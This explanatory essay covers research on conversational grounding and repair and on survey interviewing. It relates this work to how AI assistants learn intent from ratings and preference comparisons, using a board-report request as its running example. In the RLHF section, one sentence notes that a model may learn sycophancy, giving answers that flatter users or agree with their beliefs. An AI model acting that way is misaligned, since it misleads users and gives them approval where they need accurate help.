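# What conversational repair and grounding teach about learning what humans intend

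## What are grounding and repair, and what do AI systems learn from instead?

People in conversation use grounding and repair to make sure they understand one another. Grounding is how speakers and listeners keep giving each other evidence that a remark has been understood, and repair is how they deal with remarks that haven't been. Linguists, sociologists and psychologists have studied these practices since the 1970s. They matter for artificial intelligence because AI assistants learn what people want largely from much more limited evidence, such as a score for one answer or a choice between two.

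Suppose someone hands over a long document with the request "Make this report shorter for the board." The request has at least two sensible readings. The person may want fewer pages with the figures kept (reading A) or a one-page summary without the figures (reading B). Suppose also that 60% of the people who write this sentence mean A and 40% mean B. No one can tell from the wording which one a given person means.

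A colleague at the next desk would settle the matter in a few seconds by asking, "Do you mean fewer pages, or a one-page summary without the figures?" The person would answer, "Fewer pages, keep the figures." The 60/40 split would then no longer matter, because the colleague would know what this particular person wants.

### What the colleague's question accomplishes

Before they speak, the two already know many of the same things, such as which report it is, who sits on the board and that the draft is long. Psychologists call this common ground. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. Both people must know a thing, and each must also assume that the other knows it.

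Each person has only an estimate of the common ground, and the estimates can differ. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) starts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's idea that speakers presuppose whatever they take to be common ground. It adds that presuppositions vary between participants, though usually not by much. The person with the report may think it obvious that a board wants its figures, while the colleague has never thought about it.

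Grounding is the process by which people in a conversation establish that the listener has understood something well enough for their current purpose. Clark and Brennan divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan had at first uttered a question but not yet succeeded in asking it. In the request about the report, the colleague's question and the person's reply likewise belong to the acceptance phase, so the person has not succeeded in making the request until that exchange is over.

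How much understanding counts as "well enough for their present purpose" depends on the purpose. A colleague who is about to spend the afternoon cutting the document needs to know about the figures, but one who only has to say whether the job will fit into this week may not. The standard also covers only understanding, and a colleague who understands the request perfectly can still cut the wrong paragraphs. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions from AI assistants, points out that successful grounding does not guarantee that what comes next is right.

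A grounding act is an utterance that helps speakers establish shared understanding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) focus on three that bear on AI assistants. A clarification asks what an earlier remark meant, an acknowledgment ("I see") signals understanding, and a follow-up question asks for more about a remark the listener has already understood. To tell the two kinds of question apart, they use a test from earlier work, which is to put "OK" in front. "OK, when does the board meet?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up. "OK, do you mean fewer pages?" is a clarification, and it sounds odd because the speaker signals understanding and then asks for the meaning. When the listener is an AI system, a clarifying question is one it asks about the person's request before it answers or acts.

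Repair is the set of practices people use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The trouble source is the stretch of talk that caused the problem. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks use both terms in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). They preferred "repair" to "correction" because much of what they observed involved no mistake, as when a speaker searches for a name or reworks a sentence that had no audible fault. Obvious errors can also pass without comment. In the example, the trouble source is the word "shorter", though the person who used it made no error. Either party can start a repair, and it can come late. If the colleague had produced a one-page summary, the person could still have said, "No, I meant fewer pages."

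Researchers differ on whether a clarifying question is a repair. Shaikh and colleagues treat clarification as a way to avoid needing repair. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) follows conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, and counts clarification as a special case of repair, in which the listener signals the problem and the original speaker fixes it. The disagreement is mostly about which problem is meant. The colleague's question repairs a difficulty in understanding the request and prevents a larger problem, an afternoon spent on the wrong document.

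### Other meanings of "grounding"

AI researchers also use "grounding" for two things that have little to do with checking what somebody meant. One is symbol grounding, the linking of words to perception. Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, distinguish it from conversational grounding but note that the two interact. In an example of this from *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), someone points to a flower and says that it is a dahlia. The listener connects the word with what they see, which is symbol grounding, during an exchange about how to use the word, which is conversational grounding.

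In the other sense, an answer is grounded if documents support what it says. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that search the literature and write long reports. They measure citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, and separately score how well the report meets the need behind the user's question. One measure cannot replace the other. In the board example, a one-page summary could be fully grounded, with every sentence traceable to the original report, and still be of no use to a person who wanted the figures.

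### Learning from ratings and comparisons

The language model underneath an AI assistant first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, which does not by itself make it carry out requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later assistants, to do so. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate and then judged the model's own answers.

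Such judgments are mainly either ratings, which give one output a score or a thumbs up or down, or pairwise comparisons, which identify the better of two outputs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the developers broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers commonly train on relative judgments like these and often keep ratings as side information. Some interfaces let the judge indicate how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but the training may still use only which answer won.

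People cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. It takes a request and an answer and returns a number, the answer's score. A statistical formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the odds that a judge prefers one to the other. The assistant then answers a large batch of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

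Preference optimization means training a model to produce outputs like those people preferred, with or without a separate reward model. The best-known method without one is direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023. It trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

As of 2026, developers use judgments from other AI models alongside human ones and, in areas such as mathematics, automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. One reason is cost. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, while an AI model's judgment costs less than a cent.

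In much of this work, the person who judges a response is not the person who made the request. Most of the requests in the InstructGPT data came from OpenAI's customers, and contractors had to infer from the text what each customer intended. They were told to skip a request if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's reading could differ from what the customer intended. The contractors could ground their instructions by asking the research team questions in a shared chat room, but they had no such way to ground a customer's request. Given "Make this report shorter for the board" and a choice between a trimmed version and a one-page summary, a contractor would have had to guess which the customer wanted. An AI judge with only the same text would also have to guess.

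This separation is common but not universal. When users of a chat product choose between two answers to their own question, the same person asks and judges. In early work at Anthropic, another AI company, hired workers held the conversations and chose between the replies. Lambert notes that it is an open question whether one person should have both roles. One worry about combining them is sycophancy, because people may favor answers that flatter them or agree with their beliefs, and the model may learn to give such answers.

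### Requests that leave something out

The request about the report is underspecified. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not settle which actions the person intends. If the board had asked last week for a single page, the same seven words would have been clear enough without a question. The paper distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity, which it describes as a property of language itself, as when a word has two meanings.

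*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses a narrower definition. An ambiguous request has several readings, while an underspecified request poses a clear problem but omits facts needed to solve it, as when a doctor knows exactly what to find out about a patient but lacks a test result. By that definition, the board request would be ambiguous. The broader definition covers both kinds of gap, as long as the gap leaves open which output the person wants.

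Wen and colleagues sort what researchers leave out of their requests into scope (the period, place or population), terminology (the precise technical term) and preferences (such as the criteria for an answer or its format). The person with the report left out a preference.

When only one detail is missing, a single clarifying question is enough to recover it. When more is unknown, a system can use interactive preference elicitation, which is learning a person's preferences through a series of questions, each chosen in light of earlier answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes the target as a hidden profile of which criteria a person cares about and what they want on each, and every answer reveals part of it. *VISTA* (2026), a method for adapting language models to a user's values, keeps an estimate of the user, picks the question whose answer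 should help most in predicting the user's later responses, and updates the estimate after each answer. It stops when the expected gain from any further question falls below a set fraction of its initial value. An assistant that edits reports for the same person every month might first ask whether the figures should stay, and only after a yes ask which of them could move to an appendix.

People can also correct a system in words, without waiting for it to ask. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways of teaching a robot how somebody wants it to move. The person can watch two movements and pick the better one, or watch one and say what to change, for example that the robot should move faster.

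People who rate or compare outputs are judging finished work, and they often have to guess what the request meant. What do AI systems lose when a score or a choice replaces the back-and-forth of conversation, and how much of that can questions and corrections restore? In the case of the report, the question is whether an assistant that learned from thousands of judgments of other people's documents can do better for this person than go with the 60%.

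## How do people detect and fix misunderstandings in conversation?

The colleague's question about the board report is part of a procedure that people use dozens of times an hour. It has three parts: a trouble source, a signal that something is wrong, and a solution. Suppose Ben says, "I gave the draft to Anna." Carla asks, "To who?" Ben says, "To Anna," and Carla replies, "Good, she'll read it tonight." The name is the trouble source, Carla's question is the signal, and Ben's repetition is the solution. The conversation then resumes with the reply Carla would have given immediately if she had caught the name.

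The procedure doesn't always work the first time, because anything a person says can need repair, including a repair. Kendrick (2015), in *Other-initiated repair in English*, collected 227 cases from just under seven hours of recorded conversation, and in some of them the solution caused new trouble. In one recording, James asks when the others will be ready. Kerry asks, "Ready for what?" and he says, "To do the boost," which no one understands. The others ask five questions in all before he says he means leaving. Kendrick suspects James was being obscure for fun, but the same thing happens when people are serious.

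### Who signals the problem and who fixes it

Signaling a problem and fixing it are separate acts, and either the speaker or the listener can do each. Suppose Ben is telling Carla the day of a meeting. If he says, "It's on Tuesday, I mean Thursday," he does both. If he says, "It's on Tuesday," Carla asks, "Tuesday?" and he answers, "Sorry, Thursday," she signals the problem and he fixes it, which is called other-initiated repair. If he says, "It's on... what day was it?" and Carla says, "Thursday," he signals and she fixes. If he says, "It's on Tuesday," and Carla replies, "No, Thursday," she does both.

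These four possibilities are far from equally common. Schegloff and colleagues found that speakers do most of the fixing themselves, which they called the preference for self-correction. By "preference" they meant a feature of how conversation is organized, regardless of what the people in it want. They gave no counts, but said that even a casual look at recorded talk shows a very large difference.

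Part of the explanation is that the speaker gets the first chance to fix a problem. Ben can correct himself before he finishes his sentence or in the short pause after it. Carla gets her chance next, and Ben gets another after she replies. Speakers fix most problems within their own turn. Listeners also rarely interrupt to point out a problem, and they often wait a moment after the speaker has finished, which gives the speaker extra time to notice it.

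When listeners do speak up, they usually point out the problem and let the speaker fix it, even if they know the correction. In one of the recordings, a speaker says it is about three o'clock. The listener believes it is earlier but asks, "What time is it?" The speaker says, "Three, isn't it?" The listener then says they thought it was earlier, and the speaker says, "Oh, two. Sorry."

Listeners who do correct a speaker tend to soften the correction with "I think", phrase it as a question or make it a joke. Schegloff and colleagues suggest this is because a listener who understood well enough to correct the speaker also understood well enough to carry on, so a flat correction comes across as disagreement. They noted that parents seem to be an exception, correcting young children more freely, and that people may do the same with anyone who is still learning, but they had looked at only a limited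 amount of such talk.

This arrangement helps anyone trying to find out what a person intends. When the colleague asks about the board report and waits for an answer, the correction comes from the speaker, who knows what they meant.

### When the listener does not know there is a problem

A listener can only ask about a problem they notice. If the colleague had been sure that "shorter" meant a one-page summary, they wouldn't have asked, and the person who made the request would have had to catch the mistake later.

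People can detect misunderstandings because a reply usually shows how the listener took the previous remark. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) gives the example of someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine." The answer shows that the listener thought the speaker had finished and had asked a question that called for a brief report on how they were. The first speaker can compare this interpretation with what they meant, even though neither person set out to check it.

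If a reply shows that the listener misunderstood, the first speaker can make a third-position repair, so called because the correction comes third, after the original remark and the reply. In one of Schegloff's examples, from the headquarters of a civil defense organization, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open, and he starts pointing out shelters. She tells him that she means the roads, and he says "Oh!" and begins again with the roads.

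Third-position repairs have up to four parts, all of which appear in this invented exchange. Ben says, "I haven't seen the draft yet." Carla takes this as a complaint and says, "Sorry, it's been a busy week." Ben answers, "No, that's fine, I'm not complaining, I mean I don't know which folder it's in." The "no" signals a repair. "That's fine" accepts the apology, and speakers include this part almost only when the listener has heard a complaint. "I'm not complaining" rejects Carla's reading, and the words from "I mean" onward give the right one. Speakers often leave parts out, but they nearly always keep to this order. Some even break off in the middle of "I mean" to insert a part that belongs earlier.

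The correction gives the listener a second chance to reply. Carla can now tell Ben where the folder is, and her new answer shows whether she understood him this time.

Sometimes the listener works out the mistake first. In another of Schegloff's examples, Marty asks Loes, who looks after the office supplies, whether she has a calendar. She reaches for the one on her desk. He asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, and she says, "Oh, you want one." His second question makes her reconsider the first. Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair. He had only a handful of cases, because few misunderstandings last that long.

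After that, conversation has no regular place for catching the problem. It will surface only if the subject comes up again, which may never happen. Even a third-position repair can be slow to arrive. In a radio phone-in, a teenage caller talks about kids who "rob," meaning that they vandalize schools. The caller corrects the host's misunderstanding only a page and a half of transcript later, when the host says something that reveals it.

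Speakers also let misunderstandings pass. In a phone call between two sisters, Betty asks whether Bud, Ann's husband, has gone golfing. Ann thinks the question is about her and complains that she isn't allowed to do such things. Betty sympathizes, then asks about Bud as though for the first time. If Betty had dropped the subject, Ann couldn't have learned from the conversation that she had misheard. The absence of a correction is therefore only moderate evidence that a reply was right, because speakers correct an error only if they understand the reply well enough to spot it and think it worth mentioning.

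### How often people ask, and how they do it

Most of this early research was on English. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested how far its findings hold in other languages. They recorded families and friends talking informally in 12 languages from eight language families on five continents, including Dutch, Mandarin, Murrinh-Patha (spoken in northern Australia) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 cases of other-initiated repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes. After one case, the next came within 4.13 minutes 95% of the time.

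These figures leave out many problems. They exclude cases where speakers corrected themselves unprompted or made third-position repairs, and no count of this kind can include misunderstandings that nobody noticed.

In every language, people signaled trouble in the same three basic ways, which made up 92% of cases on average. The rest combined them or took more complex forms.

| Way of signaling trouble | Example | What the speaker usually does next | Average length of the signal |
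|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Repeats the whole remark | 3.7 characters |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Repeats or explains one part | 10.4 characters |
| Restricted offer | "You mean Anna?" | Confirms or rejects the suggestion | 13.0 characters |

Dingemanse and Enfield (2015) point out in *Other-initiated repair across languages* that each language has its own set of forms for initiating repair, so researchers have to compare what the forms do.

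The speaker can also tell from each type how much the listener heard and understood. Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer (2014), in *Formats for Other-Initiation of Repair Across Languages*, describe four levels at which communication can fail. The listener has to notice that someone is speaking, identify the words, understand what they mean, and recognize what the speaker wants to happen. Success at a higher level implies success at those below it. "Huh?" shows only that the listener noticed something. "Who?" shows that they understood that the speaker mentioned a person. "You mean Anna?" goes further by giving the speaker a guess to check.

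The 12-language data suggest that people use the most specific signal they can. Dingemanse and colleagues estimated the chance that a listener would choose an open request, such as "Huh?", over a more specific signal. In ordinary conditions it was 39%. It rose to 78% if there was noise during the remark, and to 76% if someone else was talking at the same time or the listener was busy with something else. It fell to 9% if the remark was an answer to a question, probably because the listener had just asked the question and knew roughly what to expect. People also became more specific when a first attempt failed. After one open request, the chance that the next signal would be another was about 17%.

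Listeners who know which part they missed tend to say so, even though saying "Huh?" every time would take them less effort and leave the work to the speaker. Dingemanse and colleagues therefore see an element of altruism in these more specific requests. That may be too generous, since a precise question also gets the listener a more useful answer.

Repair also takes surprisingly little talk. The researchers found that the trouble source was about 1.2 times as long as the signal and solution combined, even though the repair takes two turns and the trouble source only one. When they matched repairs with trouble sources at random, the repairs were 1.7 times as long as the trouble sources.

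This ratio was much the same for all three types of signal, but the types differed in how they split the effort between speaker and listener. After "Huh?", the speaker has to say everything again, while after "You mean Anna?" the speaker only has to confirm the listener's guess. Nearly half of the signals repeated some or all of the trouble source, which is an easy way to show where the problem is.

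Counting characters does not capture the time people spend thinking or the annoyance of an interruption. The speakers were also relatives and friends who already knew a lot about one another. The finding shows that repair can take very little effort under good conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how much effort a question takes between strangers.

People use "What?" and similar phrases not only to ask for a repair but also to tease, express surprise or show disbelief. Kendrick began with 278 possible repair requests in English and kept 227 after removing those that served another purpose or were borderline. Counting repairs by searching transcripts for particular words will therefore give too high a total.

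### How people establish that all is well

A listener may have stopped paying attention even when a conversation shows no signs of trouble. Clark and Brennan argue that people therefore look for positive evidence that they have been understood, as well as for signs that they haven't. The listener gives this evidence in what Clark and Brennan, following Clark and Schaefer's contribution model, call the acceptance phase.

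Listeners can accept a remark with an acknowledgment, such as "uh huh" or a nod, or with a suitable next remark, such as an answer to a question. The most basic form of acceptance is continued attention, which listeners show by keeping their eyes on the speaker. If acknowledgments were the only form, acceptance would never end, because each "uh huh" would need its own acknowledgment. A relevant answer ends the process because it both accepts the last remark and moves the conversation on.

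None of this evidence is conclusive. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note in *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986) that a listener who carries on may have misunderstood without realizing it, or may be pretending to have understood. People settle for enough evidence for their current purpose, a standard Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

People apply a stricter criterion for understanding when exact wording matters. In calls to British directory enquiries, a phone number lookup service, callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would make it useless. They would be unlikely to repeat gossip word for word. Two people in the same conversation can also have different criteria. A five-year-old may be satisfied that he knows how to work a machine while his father still has serious doubts and keeps checking.

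A speaker may do better to say something rough and let the listener help improve it than to plan every remark with care. Careful planning could avoid many of these checks, and an older view held that speakers should find wording that listeners can understand without help. Clark and Brennan argue that speakers often don't do this because they are short of time, make mistakes, and can't always tell what the listener already knows.

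Under the alternative, which they call the principle of least collaborative effort, people try to minimize their combined work from the moment one begins a remark until both accept it as understood. This explains why "Make this report shorter for the board" is an efficient thing to say to a colleague at the next desk, even though it looks careless as an instruction. Seven words and a quick question take less effort than a full specification, most of which the colleague would not need. The request becomes a poor instruction when the listener can't or doesn't ask questions.

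### Learning to say less

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs measured how this shared effort changes as two people get used to each other. They recruited eight pairs of Stanford students. The two students in each pair sat on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure from the Chinese puzzle game tangram. Many of the figures looked vaguely like people. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put their own cards in that order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times in about 25 minutes, with the same figures in a new order each time.

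In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front." By the fourth round it was "the ice skater." On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of turns they needed fell from 3.7 to about one. In the first round, matchers asked for more detail on 36% of the figures, and only 18% were settled with a simple description and an "okay". In the sixth round, 84% were. The pairs' error rate was only 2%.

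The task got easier within each round because the director had fewer cards to rule out as the matcher placed them. This mattered in the first round, when descriptions became 4.6 words shorter from each position to the next. In the sixth round the drop was only 0.4 words per position, although the cards ran out just as fast. By then the pairs had names for the figures and no longer depended on which cards were left.

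The phrase "the ice skater" worked because the matcher had heard the longer version and accepted it. The directors may also have become better at describing shapes through practice, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

Eight pairs is a small sample, and the task suited collaboration unusually well. Both students had the same goal, each figure had one correct place, and the experimenters told them about any errors after every round. By contrast, a person who asks for a shorter report may not have decided exactly what they want, and no one will check the result against a correct answer.

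### How the medium changes the cost

The students could hear each other but not see each other's cards, so they had to put everything into words. Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect how people ground what they say. Their chapter covers seven media, four of which appear here.

| Feature | What it means | Face to face | Telephone | Typed conference | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
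| Copresence | Both people are in the same place | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives about when the sender produces it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
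| Reviewability | The recipient can go back to a message | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can change a message before sending it | No | No | No | Yes |

If a medium lacks one of these features, people have to ground in some other way, which often takes more effort. People can say "okay" while someone else is talking without disrupting them, but a typed "okay" may interrupt. In an email, people have to describe an object they could point at in person. Taking turns also takes more effort by email, so people try to do more in each message. But writers can take their time and fix mistakes before anyone sees them, while a long pause in conversation can make someone seem rude or absent. Clark and Brennan predict that people will choose whichever methods take the least combined effort in the medium they have. They offer this as a framework for explaining differences between media,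 but their chapter doesn't report an experiment of its own to test it.

A typed exchange with an AI assistant falls somewhere between the last two columns. The user can revise a request before sending it and can reread the answer. But the assistant gets no nod or puzzled look while it writes, and each clarifying question means another round of reading and typing for the user. By this reasoning, the colleague's question about the board report would be more of a burden if an assistant asked it in a chat window, even with the same wording.

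### The jobs that repair does

Few repairs serve every function of repair. "Huh?" does much less than "You mean Anna?", and neither helps if the listener is confident and wrong. Separating these functions lets us judge a rating, a comparison or a question from an AI system by which ones it serves. The board report example involves six functions.

1. **Signal trouble.** The colleague lets the person know that the request isn't clear yet. "Sorry?" would be enough.
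2. **Locate it.** "Shorter in what way?" tells the person that the problem is the word "shorter", and that the colleague has understood the rest.
3. **Propose a reading.** "Do you mean fewer pages?" gives the person something definite to accept or reject.
4. **Have it confirmed.** The person who made the request says yes or no. Until then, the colleague has only a guess, however likely it may be.
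5. **Correct it after seeing the result.** If the colleague hands over a one-page summary, the person can say, "No, I meant fewer pages." This catches mistakes that the colleague had no reason to ask about.
6. **Leave a shared record.** Their common ground now includes the fact that "shorter" meant fewer pages with the figures kept. When the next board report is due, the same seven words may need no question at all.

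## What happens to understanding when people cannot ask back?

A person who judges an AI system's answer to someone else's request usually can't ask what the request meant. Survey researchers have measured how a similar restriction affects understanding, because many surveys forbid interviewers to explain the questions. In a strictly standardized interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written. If the respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer repeats the question or says something like "Whatever it means to you."

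The rule exists because interviewers who explained questions in their own words might push people toward particular answers, and respondents would no longer all hear the same question. Scripts also save money. *Quantitative conversations*, a paper on rapport in survey interviews, lists shorter interviews and less training among the reasons most survey organizations prefer scripts. But the rule works only if people who hear the same words take them to mean the same thing.

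### Simple and complicated cases

The psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested that assumption in a 1997 laboratory experiment. Interviewers telephoned respondents and asked questions from US government surveys, such as whether someone had bought household furniture in the past year. The respondents answered from invented documents, so every question had a correct answer. Half of the cases were simple, such as a receipt for an end table, and half were complicated, such as a receipt for a floor lamp, which the survey's definition does not count as furniture.

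Some interviewers kept to the script. Others read out the question as written but could then explain it however they liked, whether or not the respondent asked. Schober and Conrad call this conversational interviewing. *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* reports that respondents gave almost perfect answers with either method in simple cases. In complicated cases, they were right 28% of the time with the script and 87% of the time in conversational interviews. The conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

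The researchers later tried three intermediate methods, which limited who could start an explanation or how the interviewer could word it. Conrad and Schober compare all five methods in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*.

| Who could start an explanation | Wording of the explanation | Correct answers in complicated cases |
|---|---|---|
| No one | None | 28% |
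| Respondent only | Official definition | 59% |
| Respondent only | Interviewer's own words | 55% |
| Respondent or interviewer | Official definition | 66% |
| Respondent or interviewer | Interviewer's own words | 87% |

Letting respondents ask for help roughly doubled their accuracy. Most of the remaining gain came when interviewers could both volunteer an explanation and put it in their own words. Allowing them to do only one of these made little difference.

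Across the five methods, accuracy rose by about 7% with each extra minute of interviewing. The longer methods also gave interviewers more useful things to say, so extra time alone might not help.

### Interviews about people's own lives

In the laboratory, half of the cases were complicated by design. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) tested how much explanations matter in an ordinary survey. Professional interviewers called 227 people across the United States twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions each time, five about housing and five about purchases. The first interview was always standardized. The second was standardized for 118 people and conversational for 109.

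People changed 11.0% of their answers when the second interview was standardized and 21.8% when it was conversational. One respondent said in the first interview that five people lived in the home, then mentioned a sister at college. The interviewer asked how many people the respondent would say lived there and wrote down five. A week later, a different interviewer explained that people away at school didn't count, and the respondent said, "Okay then four."

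A changed answer isn't necessarily more accurate, so the interviewers also asked people to list the purchases behind each "yes." In the standardized second interviews, 57% of the listed purchases fit the official definitions, the same share as a week earlier, compared with 95% in the conversational ones. Many of the misunderstandings would not have changed the answer, because someone who bought both a table and a lamp is right to say yes to the furniture question even if they wrongly count the lamp.

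Explanations added less time than in the laboratory. The typical conversational interview lasted nine minutes, compared with five for a standardized one. But much of the added talk had no visible effect. In the 17 transcribed conversational interviews, interviewers explained 143 questions, and after 108 of those explanations the respondent gave the same answer as the week before.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Conversational interviewers also warned people that official definitions might differ from their own and encouraged them to ask, so the results can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the explanations. The researchers had no independent records to check the answers against.

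From these results, Conrad and Schober estimate very roughly that people's circumstances are complicated about 11% of the time. If that is right, everyone answers the simple cases correctly, and the laboratory figures hold for the complicated ones, then a standardized survey would get about 92% of answers right and a conversational one about 99%. The standardized survey would look accurate overall while getting most of the complicated cases wrong.

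### Whether answers depend on who explains

Defenders of standardized interviews worry that interviewers will explain questions badly, or differently from one another. In the US telephone study, the five conversational interviewers gave accurate definitions for 116 of the 121 questions they defined, and each made one mistake. But this doesn't show that the worry is unfounded, because there were only five of them and they were well trained.

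A larger test came from a national face-to-face survey in Germany. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, measured how closely answers collected by the same interviewer resembled one another. A strong resemblance would suggest that interviewers were shaping the answers. Conversational interviewing improved the answers and rarely increased this resemblance. Where it did, the increase was slight and harmed the survey's estimates less than the more accurate answers helped them.

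Interviewers can affect survey results even when they don't talk freely. *Nonresponse and measurement error variance among interviewers in standardized and conversational interviewing* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2017) compared people's answers with official values. In both standardized and conversational interviews, differences between interviewers tended to come more from errors in the answers than from differences in who agreed to take part.

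Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018), in *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, studied 111 of the recordings in detail and found that the German interviewers sometimes gave explanations even when respondents had shown no sign of confusion. They point out that unnecessary explanations may make surveys longer and more expensive. But some of these explanations may have been useful, because people who confidently misunderstand a question don't seem confused. For example, the respondent with the sister at college said "Five" without hesitation in the second interview, too.

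### Questions with no correct answer

Judging which of two AI answers is better is more like giving an opinion than counting bedrooms. In *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) tested whether explanations also help with opinions, using a University of Michigan telephone survey with 490 respondents. After the usual interview, which typically lasted about 34 minutes, respondents were asked five factual questions and five opinion questions again. The interviewers kept to the script with some respondents and offered explanations to the others.

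People changed 6.8% of their factual answers with the script and 9.0% with explanations. They changed 19.7% of their opinion answers with the script and 27.8% with explanations. Explanations added about a minute to the repeated questions. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that conversational interviewing improves understanding of both kinds of question.

The evidence for opinions is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the earlier telephone study, the lists of purchases showed that people had moved closer to the intended meaning. There is no such check for opinions, so a change could mean that the person understood the question better or that the explanation influenced them.

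Some explanations gave respondents a new scale. Interviewers asked how risky it is to drive while drowsy, and could explain that "extremely risky" meant causing an accident every time. Someone who considers drowsy driving very dangerous might then choose a milder answer without changing their mind about the danger. The researchers left this question out of one analysis and still found that explaining the answer options changed more answers than explaining the question did. *Conversational interviewing and the comprehension of opinion questions* (Hubbard, Antoun and Conrad, 2012), an early conference report on the same experiment, attributed most of the overall effect to one opinion question and one factual question.

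With the script alone, nearly one in five opinions changed within a single phone call, even though no one explained anything. This result may matter more to anyone who collects judgments.

### What speakers lose without a listener

In the surveys, the listener needed an explanation. Speakers also depend on listeners, because they adjust what they are saying when they see or hear how the listeners react.

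Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, asked pairs of Stanford students to build ten small Lego models. One student, the director, had a finished model and told the other, the builder, how to copy it. In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's blocks and hands. In another 14, a low barrier hid them, but the two could still talk. In 10 more pairs, the director recorded instructions on tape for the builder to use later.

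Pairs were much slower when the director couldn't see the builder's work, and builders made many more errors when they had only a recording. They could stop and rewind the tape, but they couldn't get the director to explain an unclear instruction. Directors who could see the work often changed a sentence halfway through, when the builder held up a block or moved it toward the wrong place.

People understand a conversation less well when they can hear all of it but can't join in. Clark and Krych cite earlier experiments by Schober and Clark in which overhearers made more errors in understanding than the people being addressed. The speaker checks whether the addressee has understood and adjusts to that person, but an overhearer who gets lost can't ask for clarification.

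A listener's reactions can also affect how well a speaker expresses themselves. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000), one person in each of 63 pairs of strangers told the other about a narrow escape. Listeners who were given a distracting task reacted less, and they were especially unlikely to react to what was happening in the story, for instance by looking worried when a truck went over an embankment. Their partners told the stories significantly less well, particularly the endings. It seems plausible that people would also explain a request less clearly to an unresponsive listener, but the experiment only tested storytelling.

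People can learn to communicate without immediate feedback. Clark and Krych point out that journalists and novelists get none, yet readers still seem to understand them, apparently because training and revision have taught these writers to avoid misunderstandings. Someone typing a quick request has usually had little such training and revised very little.

### When people can ask but don't

People often don't ask questions when they are allowed to. Even with the most flexible method in the laboratory, respondents asked for help in only 47% of complicated cases. In the transcribed telephone interviews, respondents asked about just 6 of 165 questions, although the interviewers had encouraged them to ask if they had the slightest doubt.

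People may be too embarrassed to ask what an ordinary word means, or they may not want to make the effort. To reduce both obstacles, the researchers put the questions on a computer, where respondents could click on a word to see its definition. Conrad and Schober report that people who had been told only that definitions were available clicked in 23% of complicated cases, less often than people had asked on the telephone. When the instructions stressed that they needed the definitions to understand the questions correctly, they clicked in 83%. It seems that people failed to ask mainly because they didn't suspect they might be misunderstanding the questions.

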